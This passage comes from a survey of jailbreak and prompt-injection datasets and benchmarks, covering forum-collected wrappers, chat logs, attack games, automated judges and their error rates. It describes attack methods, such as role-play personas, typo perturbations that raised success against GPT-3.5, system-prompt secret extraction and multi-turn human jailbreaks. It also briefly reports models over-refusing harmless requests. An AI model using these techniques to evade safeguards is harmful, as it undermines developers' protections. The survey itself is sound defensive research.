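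The remaining 104 raters still disagreed often. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, though that figure seems to include the careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues' in-house safety experts also disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

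Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons for the disagreement. For each DICES rater, they trained a small model that predicts "unsafe" when certain features occur together, such as a user making false claims and the chatbot changing the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's messages as well as the chatbot's reply. Others thought changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful message, or objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question. The guidelines didn't settle either point. Xu and colleagues had built their 2020 safety system around changing the subject, so raters who objected to that would have labeled many of its intended replies unsafe.

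Clearer instructions fix disagreements caused by misunderstanding, and a more specific policy fixes those caused by ambiguity, but neither removes a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues also found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. But their 43,050 ratings include those from the 19 careless raters, so some of the unusual rules may reflect poor work.

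Raters' demographics explain little of their disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found that demographics only weakly predicted the DICES ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% in a model that allowed the traits to interact. Even with a demographically balanced panel, it is therefore still necessary to keep each person's rating.

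### What a single label hides

Most datasets use only three to five raters per item. Suppose 40% of people would consider a certain reply harmful. With three raters chosen at random, the majority will say "harmful" 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is asked. More raters would make the label stable, but it still wouldn't show how much people disagree. A panel of 100 would almost always label the reply "safe", the same label it would give a reply that only 5% of people consider harmful.

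Averages can also hide disagreement. A prompt that everyone rates 50 out of 100 has the same mean as one that half the raters score 0 and the other half 100. In the *PluriHarms* ratings, Li and colleagues found that raters disagreed most at middle to high levels of harm, where developers have to decide what a filter should block. They chose mostly borderline prompts, so their data doesn't show how common such disagreement is in ordinary traffic.

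Discarding disputed items can also bias a result, for example by making models look safer. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, had two raters judge 525 model replies, and they disagreed on 143. Of the replies they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. Another rater then judged 57 of the disputed replies harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

If a dataset keeps every rater's vote, a developer can choose the threshold for blocking later. It might block replies about weapons if one rater in five objects but require a majority to block crude jokes. Developers can also use disputed items to find where a policy needs clarifying. The main objection is that a filter must either block a message or let it through, and a company with a fixed policy needs consistent verdicts. But the company can derive those verdicts from stored individual votes, and nobody can recover the votes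 from a published majority label.

### A score that changed meaning

The archive's automatic score can be misread when other researchers reuse it. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested whether language models give less toxic answers after discussing them with other models. They took the opening messages of the 5% of conversations with the highest harmlessness scores, then used the top 100 as test prompts, which they describe as known to elicit toxic responses. In the archive, though, a high score means that even the assistant's worst reply was relatively harmless, so their procedure, taken literally, picked the attacks that had failed most clearly.

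Chern and colleagues may have reversed the scale without saying so. Their published examples include requests for help with drugs and card fraud, but these don't show whether they reversed it, because a model can earn a high score by refusing an obviously harmful request. The direction of the scale matters because failed attacks make an easier test.

Keeping only the opening message changes what the score means, even if the scale was reversed. The score rates the worst reply anywhere in a conversation, which may have come several turns later, after the attacker had changed approach. It also depends on which model replied, and the archive mixes models with very different defences. Chern and colleagues could still compare their own systems fairly because every system received the same prompts. They scored the answers with two toxicity classifiers, one trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. This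 was an early case of the automated judging that later jailbreak benchmarks relied on.

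## 2023: attacks collected from chat logs, forums and online games

By 2023 researchers no longer had to hire people to attack chatbots, because many users of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, were already trying to get around its rules. Some wanted explicit stories, some wanted attention from other forum members and, once contests began, some wanted prize money. These attackers often used role-play, which Anthropic's 2022 archive lacks, but their motives also determined which attacks ended up in the data.

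### Wrappers shared on forums

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues later reused the collection.

Most of the labels identifying prompts as jailbreaks came from the people who posted them. On two Reddit forums, the team selected prompts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". It also included every prompt from a forum and a website devoted to jailbreaking, and prompts from another site that had the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text. Researchers judged prompts individually only for two small existing datasets.

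As a check, three people labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the regular prompts. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.925, far higher than the 0.32 to 0.55 for Anthropic's archive, probably because recognising a jailbreak prompt is easier than judging how harmful a reply is. Kappa measures agreement among the three people, not the error rate of the tags. Piet and colleagues kept only about a third of the JailbreakHub posts they examined.

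To find families of related prompts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5 and used an algorithm to find densely linked groups, which gave them 131 families. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families circulated for 42 days on average. The larger ones circulated for 208 days and reached seven sources.

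These lifespans measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. The families help keep copies of the same wrapper from appearing in both the training and test data, but a heavily reworded or translated copy can end up in a different family.

Forums also over-represent attacks that people are willing to share. One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to repost them publicly, to avoid detection.

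### Personas with no harmful request

Many forum posts contain a wrapper but no attack goal. For example, a template might tell the model to play a retired repairman and answer questions in character. A user could then ask how vending machines work or how to rob one. If someone posts the template under "Bypass & Personas", it may be labeled malicious even though it neither requests anything harmful nor tells the model to ignore its rules. Training a classifier on such labels can cause over-refusal. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to regular prompts, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character, so mislabeling could affect many innocent users.

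Other templates tell the model to drop its rules. It is reasonable to label these as attack attempts, but whether the goal is harmful depends on the request that someone adds. *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists 448 templates separately from 161 harmful requests, so a developer can put harmful and harmless requests into the same template and label each combination. The accompanying paper, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), also studies how 92 people with different backgrounds wrote jailbreaks.

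A defence can be wrong in the same way as a label. Shen and colleagues took 55 wrappers from the 11 largest families, combined each with 390 forbidden questions and tried every combination five times. The table shows the share of attempts that got an answer from three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Questions without a wrapper | Average across wrappers | Most effective wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
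| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures without a wrapper are high partly because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model usually gave. The November version refused far more of the wrapped questions but no more of the unwrapped ones. When the team put harmless questions such as "what is the result of 1 + 1" into wrappers that had stopped working, the model also refused them.

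Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The model's resistance depended heavily on the prompts' exact wording. Introducing typos into 5% of the words raised the average attack success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, and the highest from 47.7% to 77.8%. The model had improved more at resisting familiar prompts than at resisting the technique behind them.

### Chat logs and the rarity of attacks

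Chat logs show what people ask after entering a jailbreak prompt and how the model replies. Most of the conversations are ordinary, so researchers must search for the attacks. The three main logs are labeled differently, and only ToxicChat has a separate label for jailbreak attempts.

| Log | Size | Share labelled | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 opening messages | 7.1% toxic; 1.75% jailbreak attempts | Four researchers, after an automatic filter |
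| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 5.4% with unsafe content | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
| WildChat | 1.04 million conversations | 10.5% of user messages toxic | Either of two classifiers |

To reduce labelling work for ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues skipped messages that Perspective, an older toxicity filter, scored very low. This removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. In a trial on hand-labelled messages, the same cut-off missed only one of 48 toxic ones. It may have missed a larger share of jailbreaks, since a politely worded jailbreak prompt can get a low toxicity score. Two researchers read each remaining message, and the team discussed every disagreement.

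Existing filters did badly on the resulting data. HateBERT is a model trained on abusive social media posts, and ToxiGen is an older toxicity dataset.

| Filter | Precision on toxic messages | Recall on toxic messages | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% |
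| Classifier trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The two commercial filters missed nearly everything. HateBERT caught many more messages, but it was no more precise than flagging messages at random. The ToxiGen classifier caught almost as many jailbreaks as the one trained on ToxicChat, but raised far more false alarms. The test half contains only about 90 jailbreaks, so small differences in the last column mean little.

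*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains conversations with 25 models, collected from the same Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The paper counts a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged any user message, and as a success if it flagged any reply. This definition includes plain requests for explicit stories but can miss a request for weapon instructions wrapped in polite language. The classifier's low recall on ToxicChat suggests that it also missed a lot of harmful content here.

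Attempt rates varied widely even between similar models. By this count, 3.2% of conversations with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna were jailbreak attempts, compared with 22.8% for the 33-billion-parameter version. The two models may have had different users, or a few people may have sent many of the messages. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that someone may have submitted by script, and they deliberately left duplicates in the data.

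They also used the log to train a moderation model on 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories and 1,000 normal ones, with explanations written by GPT-4. On a small test built around harmful messages that OpenAI's older classifier had missed, the trained model's F1 was 0.65, up from 0.35 before training. GPT-4 scored 0.71. OpenAI's newer classifier scored 0.36, but the choice of test messages put it at a disadvantage.

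The choice of classifier strongly affects which toxic messages are found in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on the user messages, and only 36% of the messages flagged by either classifier were flagged by both. When the team checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged as toxic, 89% were sexual. The service was free and anonymous, and people had shared links to it on Reddit, so it probably attracted more of these requests than an ordinary chatbot would.

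Zhao and colleagues also counted seven well-known jailbreak prompts, which together appeared 9,845 times. They treated a jailbreak as successful if a toxicity classifier flagged the reply. By that measure, the most common prompt, a persona for writing erotica, succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 16% for "Do Anything Now". A general-purpose jailbreak prompt can produce harmful answers that a toxicity classifier wouldn't flag, so the gap may partly reflect what people asked for.

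The definition of a jailbreak can also affect a study's broader conclusions. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six collections in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations. However, they defined a jailbreak by toxic content, whatever the user intended, which includes crude, direct requests and leaves out elaborate wrappers with no toxic language. In JailbreakHub, where people had labelled the wrappers directly, jailbreaks were about 1.5 times as long as regular prompts.

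### Games with an automatic referee

In a game, a program can check whether the attacker has won. The three main game collections from this period mostly cover prompt injection, since players try to override a developer's instructions and the output they want is harmless.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023) describes an online game in which each player guards a pretend bank account. The player writes instructions for GPT-3.5 to say "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code, and other players try to get in without the code. The game produced 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct.

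*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with $37,500 in prizes. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts, trying to make models output a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead of doing the task the models had been given, such as translating a sentence.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams hid a secret in a system prompt and then attacked one another's defences. The records of its 137,063 conversations are unusually complete because they include the system prompt, the filters and the text before and after each filter.

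Success rates in the contests depended heavily on what was counted. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of prompts in the practice area succeeded, compared with 83.2% of formally submitted prompts. In the SaTML contest, attackers extracted the secret in only 4% of conversations, but they broke all 44 defences at least once.

Automatic checking removes much of the label noise, but not all. A search for the exact access code misses replies that only hint at it, so Toyer and colleagues also looked for players who entered the right code immediately after an attack. In the SaTML contest, a conversation counted as successful if the team submitted a correct guess linked to it. A team could extract one character per conversation and get a success label only for the last, or extract the whole secret and submit it from a new, empty conversation, which then got the label. Debenedetti and colleagues found that both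 problems were rare. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time, so one run may not give a reliable label.

Players' attacks are also repetitive. Only 30% of the opening messages in the SaTML data are distinct, and fewer than 5% of conversations have distinct first 20 characters. In Tensor Trust, players copied ideas from attacks that had broken into their own accounts. Most began by asking directly, then adopted a particular role-play and later switched to a rare word that confused GPT-3.5.

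The rules of these games encourage some attacks that make little sense elsewhere. HackAPrompt required the model to output an exact phrase, so an extra full stop counted as failure. Some players added thousands of words of filler to leave the model no room to write anything after the phrase. This tactic would be useless to someone who wanted a long harmful answer.

Some attacks also work outside the game. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks to request a political joke that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. More dangerous requests needed extra hand-written jailbreak text.

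Another benefit is that the data includes multi-turn attacks. In the SaTML contest, 32% of successful conversations had more than one message from the attacker, compared with about 18% of unsuccessful ones. Extra messages may help an attack succeed, but attackers may also continue longer when an attempt is going well.

Toyer and colleagues built a benchmark from the game records. They removed near-duplicate defences and kept only those that accepted the right code on at least two of three reference models. They then randomly paired these defences with attacks that had worked in the game, and kept the pairs in which the attack fooled at least two reference models. Manual checks left 775 attacks that overrode the instructions and 569 that extracted the code. The reference models score badly on this benchmark partly because the team chose attacks that had succeeded against them.

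LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* later applied the game format to jailbreaking, with players competing to make models say forbidden words. Its scoring system rates players, models and target words separately, so a model is less likely to look weak just because it faced better attackers, a problem that also affected Anthropic's archive.

### Choosing among the sources

| Source | Attacker's motive | Size | How success is known | Duplication | Realism |
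|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | Sharing tricks, status | 1,405 jailbreaks | Researchers test the prompts later | 131 families of similar text | Real wrappers, often with no request |
| ToxicChat | Personal use, curiosity | About 180 jailbreaks | No success label | Not reported | Real opening messages only |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Testing and comparing models | 1 million conversations | Classifier flags a reply | Repeats and possible scripts | Real conversations, mostly from hobbyists and researchers |
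| WildChat | Free, anonymous access | 1.04 million conversations | Classifier flags a reply | Seven prompts appear 9,845 times | Real conversations, with much sexual content |
| Tensor Trust | Game money and rank | 126,808 attacks | Program checks the output | 55% distinct | Artificial goal |
| HackAPrompt | Cash prizes | Over 600,000 prompts | Program checks the output | Repeats and spam left in | Artificial goal, realistic tasks |
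| SaTML contest | Cash prizes and travel grants | 137,063 conversations | Team submits the secret | 30% distinct opening messages | Artificial goal, layered defences |

Later projects use JailbreakHub mainly as a source of wrappers and ToxicChat to train and test guard classifiers. WildJailbreak, a refusal-training set from 2024, took attack techniques from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The game collections are better suited to training prompt-injection detectors and testing whether a model follows its developer's instructions. Later contests kept the game format but used AI agents as targets.

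The two large chat logs also provide examples of ordinary use, after some cleaning. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations after excluding those tagged as adversarial or explicit. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of evaluation sessions, in which users tend to try adversarial prompts early. A false-positive rate measured on that log may therefore differ from the rate in an ordinary service.

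WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic in the later months and used only data from before September 2024.

### Consent, personal data and licences

Contest players had the clearest notice that researchers would publish their data. Tensor Trust disclosed this in its consent form, and SaTML participants agreed to the publication of every conversation. WildChat users had to accept a data agreement and then separately confirm that others could publish or share their data. The Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena relied on their terms of use.

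Forum users gave no such agreement. Shen and colleagues treated the posts as public data, reported results in aggregate and did not try to identify anyone. Their ethics board did not consider the work human-subjects research. But some of the Discord servers required an invitation, and some members had asked that their prompts not be shared elsewhere, so part of the collection was arguably not public.

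Logs shared with consent can still contain personal data. *Trust No Bot* (2024) detected personal information in over 70% of WildChat queries after the original clean-up, and almost 15% mentioned sensitive topics such as drug use or sexual preferences. The 70% figure may include names that identify nobody, such as those of characters in a story. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of a separate set of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. They mostly revealed themselves through context, such as details about their work or health, which a search for names and phone numbers can't find.

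Attack logs pose a particular privacy problem because the people recorded in them may have asked for things they would not want linked to them. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves instead of sending it to crowdworkers, and manually removed the personal data they found.

Licences and access rules also affect reuse. The Vicuna demo told users that it might distribute their conversations under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. WildChat was first released under its institute's own ImpACT licence, while the larger version uses an open-data licence that also requires attribution. Lin and colleagues added an access-request form to ToxicChat, partly because attackers could search the data for messages that get past filters trained on it.

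## 2023 to 2024: fixed jailbreak benchmarks and errors in judging success

Many posts in JailbreakHub were wrappers without an attack goal. The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 instead fixed a list of goals, left attackers to supply the wrappers, and used an automated judge to decide which attempts succeeded. Until then, most research groups had chosen their own goals and judges. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different set-ups, which made their results almost impossible to compare.

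### Four lists of goals

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to test a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request. AdvBench's judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Three successors followed in early 2024: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) prioritized publishing the attacks themselves, while *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) focused on whether the replies were useful to an attacker.

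| Benchmark | Fixed goals | What the attacker supplies | Judge | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 500 harmful requests | Text added to each request | Search for refusal phrases | 70% and 56% agreement in later teams' tests |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours, 410 of them reserved for testing | Prompts for each behaviour | Fine-tuned Llama 2 model; text matching for copyright | 93.2% agreement |
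| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | A prompt for each goal, with a record of how the attacker found it | Llama 3 70B with written instructions | 90.7% agreement on 300 examples |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | A method for rewriting the requests | GPT-4o-mini with a scoring guide, or a small fine-tuned model | Average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

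The benchmarks' scores measure different things. HarmBench reports the share of test prompts that succeed, JailbreakBench the share of goals, and StrongREJECT an average quality score. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of a reply could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (pieces of words).

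The teams also disagreed about what makes a good goal. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests asked for bomb-making instructions, and that other lists included questions that nobody could answer or that models answered without refusing. They chose requests that the leading models refused but that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes replies easy to check. Mazeika and colleagues saw easily searchable answers as a weakness, since a model that repeats them adds little danger. One of them spent ten minutes searching for an answer to each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half. The same test on 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with a document or other details that the model has to use, turned up no answers.

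JailbreakBench is the closest of the four to an archive of recorded attacks. It stores each prompt with the reply, the verdict and the number of queries the attacker needed. Chao and colleagues replayed the most popular wrapper from JailbreakChat, and it succeeded on 90% of goals against Vicuna but on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect OpenAI had patched its models against it. The best automated attack, which adjusted its prompts to each model, succeeded on 78% of goals against the same GPT-4, so resisting a well-known old wrapper did not mean the model could resist other attacks. Llama 2's score of zero is weaker evidence of safety because the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

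### What the judges got wrong

StrongREJECT's scoring guide asks a language model whether the reply was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. The repairman's story contains no method. If the judge rates it 0 for specificity and 0.5 for how convincing it is, the score is 0.25.

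To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate replies to prompts made by applying 17 jailbreak methods to 60 of the requests. Three of the four models seldom gave harmful answers, so the team added Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety training. They treated the median rating for each of the 1,361 replies as correct. In the table, a positive bias means a judge overstated success. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of jailbreak methods for GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match).

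| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Model asked whether the reply was a refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| PICT, a model asked about a category of harm | +0.232 | 0.291 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a harmfulness rating | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| PAIR, a rating of rule-breaking | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
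| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring guide | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Counting any reply without a refusal as a success produced the largest errors and tended to rank less effective jailbreak methods higher. The moderation classifier made the opposite mistake, scoring harmful replies too low. Its error was 0.761 on replies that people considered at least partly harmful, and its average error looks moderate only because many replies were harmless. Souly and colleagues designed both the most accurate judge and the test, so the test could have favoured their judge, but HarmBench's judge, from a different team, did almost as well.

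Useless answers are common because jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The methods that were best at getting other models to answer tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. This loss of quality helps explain some inflated claims. An earlier paper reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, most replies were vague or incoherent.

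Counting a useless answer as a success is not always a judging error, though. HarmBench deliberately counts any clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, even if the resulting code doesn't run, because it measures whether the model's safeguards held rather than how capable the model is. That definition suits refusal training, since a developer wants the model to decline whether or not its answer would have been useful. StrongREJECT's definition is better for estimating how much an attacker gains.

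Judges can also miss harmful answers in disguised text. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same replies to sort into refusals, evasions, harmful answers and gibberish. On one set of 900 replies, Llama 3.1 8B found no harmful answers, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128. The two still agreed on 78.0% of labels because most of the replies were refusals. A judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have agreed on about 72%.

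Llama had labelled most of the 128 replies "evasion", which the instructions defined partly by fiction, general overviews and disclaimers. Many wrappers make a model answer in those styles. Nearly half of the 128 replies came from requests phrased as questions about the past, and Llama recognised none of these as harmful. The reference judge may also be too lenient. In a small sample from the same set, people found harmful answers in about 28% of replies, compared with the reference judge's 15%. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, because a count of zero would reveal this failure when an agreement rate hides it.

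### Audits from 2026

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the harshest recent audit of automated judges. Its team attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench goals and used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge to pick out the apparent successes. People labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful when the details were wrong. Four other judges did little better than chance, on average, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

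Other audits are much more favourable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 replies and found 89.5% agreement with people for StrongREJECT, 88.3% for HarmBench and 92.3% for JADES, a newer method that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. JADES's developers had collected and labelled those replies, but JADES also came first on another team's dataset. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four judges before choosing HarmBench's, which agreed with people on 82% of one sample and 90% of another.

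The samples explain much of the disagreement, as the results for HarmBench's judge show.

| Labelled sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's own validation set | 93.2% |
| JailbreakBench's examples, a third of them harmless requests | 78.3% |
| The 400 replies in Mu's comparison, including refusals | 88.3% |
| Replies to plain requests that another judge had already flagged | 45% and 58%, for two models |

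The first sample probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because Mazeika and colleagues developed the judge to do well on it. The last sample is unusually hard because StrongREJECT's judge had already marked every reply in it as successful, so it contains few of the obvious refusals that raise agreement elsewhere. That makes it a poor measure of a judge's accuracy on all attempts, but it is a good guide to how far researchers can trust the attempts that a judge marks as successful.

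The accuracy of automated evaluators also varies by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used three together, and they matched human judgments on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks.

### How selection magnifies small errors

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them truly succeed. The judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but mislabels 2% of the failures as successes.

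| | Marked successful | Marked failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 97.9% of attempts, yet only 90 of the 288 attempts it marks as successful (31%) actually succeeded. The measured ASR by attempts is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. Scoring by goal makes the error worse. If the attacker makes 100 attempts at a goal and all of them fail, the judge has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of marking at least one as successful, assuming independent errors. The benchmark would then count that goal as broken.

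False positives can make attacks that rely on many tries look better than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal and keeps the reply that a judge considers most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

The judge's precision, like a guard classifier's, depends on the share of attempts that succeed. If 30% of the attempts succeeded, 95% of those it marked as successful would be real successes. A judge that developers checked on an easily broken model can therefore become unreliable as the model becomes harder to break, even if the judge stays the same.

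A developer who builds a training set from the 288 attacks judged successful will include 198 that failed. This may do only modest damage to refusal training. The model should still refuse a failed attack with a harmful goal, so the example is correct but teaches the model little new. But if the attacker's rewording turned the request into an innocent question, training the model to refuse it teaches over-refusal.

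The errors matter more if the developer trains on the replies. A classifier for harmful outputs would learn from 198 harmless replies labelled as harmful and only 90 replies correctly given that label. In preference training, the developer might present the repairman's harmless story as the reply to avoid. The labels on attempts marked as failed are much more accurate, with only ten errors in 9,712.

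The errors are also not random. The 198 false successes contain a disproportionate number of replies that confuse the judge, such as those that repeat the harmful request without answering it. If the developer then generates variations on the "successful" attacks, the collection can fill with wrappers that are better at fooling the judge than at getting harmful answers. The ten missed successes may also share a disguise, and the training set would then lack examples of it.

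A second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would keep 81 of the real successes and about four of the false ones, raising precision to 95%. But judges often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. Human review is more dependable, and reading 288 attempts is far less work than reading 10,000.

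### Human attackers with more than one turn

Most of the attacks on these benchmarks were automated and used a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red teamers at the data company Scale AI attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in multi-turn conversations, using 240 HarmBench goals. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per goal, and the team could assign up to three attackers to a goal if earlier attempts failed. An apparent success counted only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

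Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal signals when it begins to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to withstand tampering with those signals, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a reply. The table gives ASR by goal. Under "Any automated attack", a goal counts as a success if at least one of six automated attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | Human attackers | Best single automated attack | Any automated attack |
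|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' paper) | 0% (from its developers' paper) |

The paper's headline result is a human success rate above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. This holds for LAT and CYGNET, but the human rate against RR was lower, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. Humans still succeeded more often than all the automated attacks combined against every defence that the team tested both ways. Automated attack scores also misranked the defences for human attackers, who broke CYGNET more often than RR.

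The human attackers had the advantages of both human skill and extra turns, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gap. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody had asked them to try with a single message. The team left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet public.

The human and automated attacks also had different resources. The human attackers cost far more and could choose among three settings for the randomness of the model's replies, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the humans lacked. The comparison for CYGNET is the weakest because Li and colleagues took the automated results from the developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

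Judging errors probably didn't create the gap. GPT-4o accepted many useless replies to automated attacks, but the team counted a success only if a person agreed. GPT-4o also rejected 6% to 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had approved, which lowered the human scores.

The team released its successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each record includes the main tactic, the time taken and the attacker's comments on the design. The team removed all the model's replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The records can supply attacks for refusal training or for an input classifier, but without the replies they can't be used to train an output classifier, and other researchers can't recheck the success labels. The dataset also has no failed conversations, so a classifier trained on it could learn to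 recognise long, probing exchanges without learning what makes an attack succeed.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about current models, but the benchmarks' goals and judges are still in use. Bin Safi used AdvBench requests in November 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* took its goals from HarmBench, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* used HarmBench's judge in September. The human labels are now also used to test new judges. For example, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) checks its classifiers against the human labels from StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

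Researchers have also become more cautious about relying on one judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports results from several judges. When checked against human ratings, a GPT-based judge counted fewer harmless answers as successful attacks than Meta's Llama Guard did, but its overall agreement with people was especially low on replies from two of the tested models.

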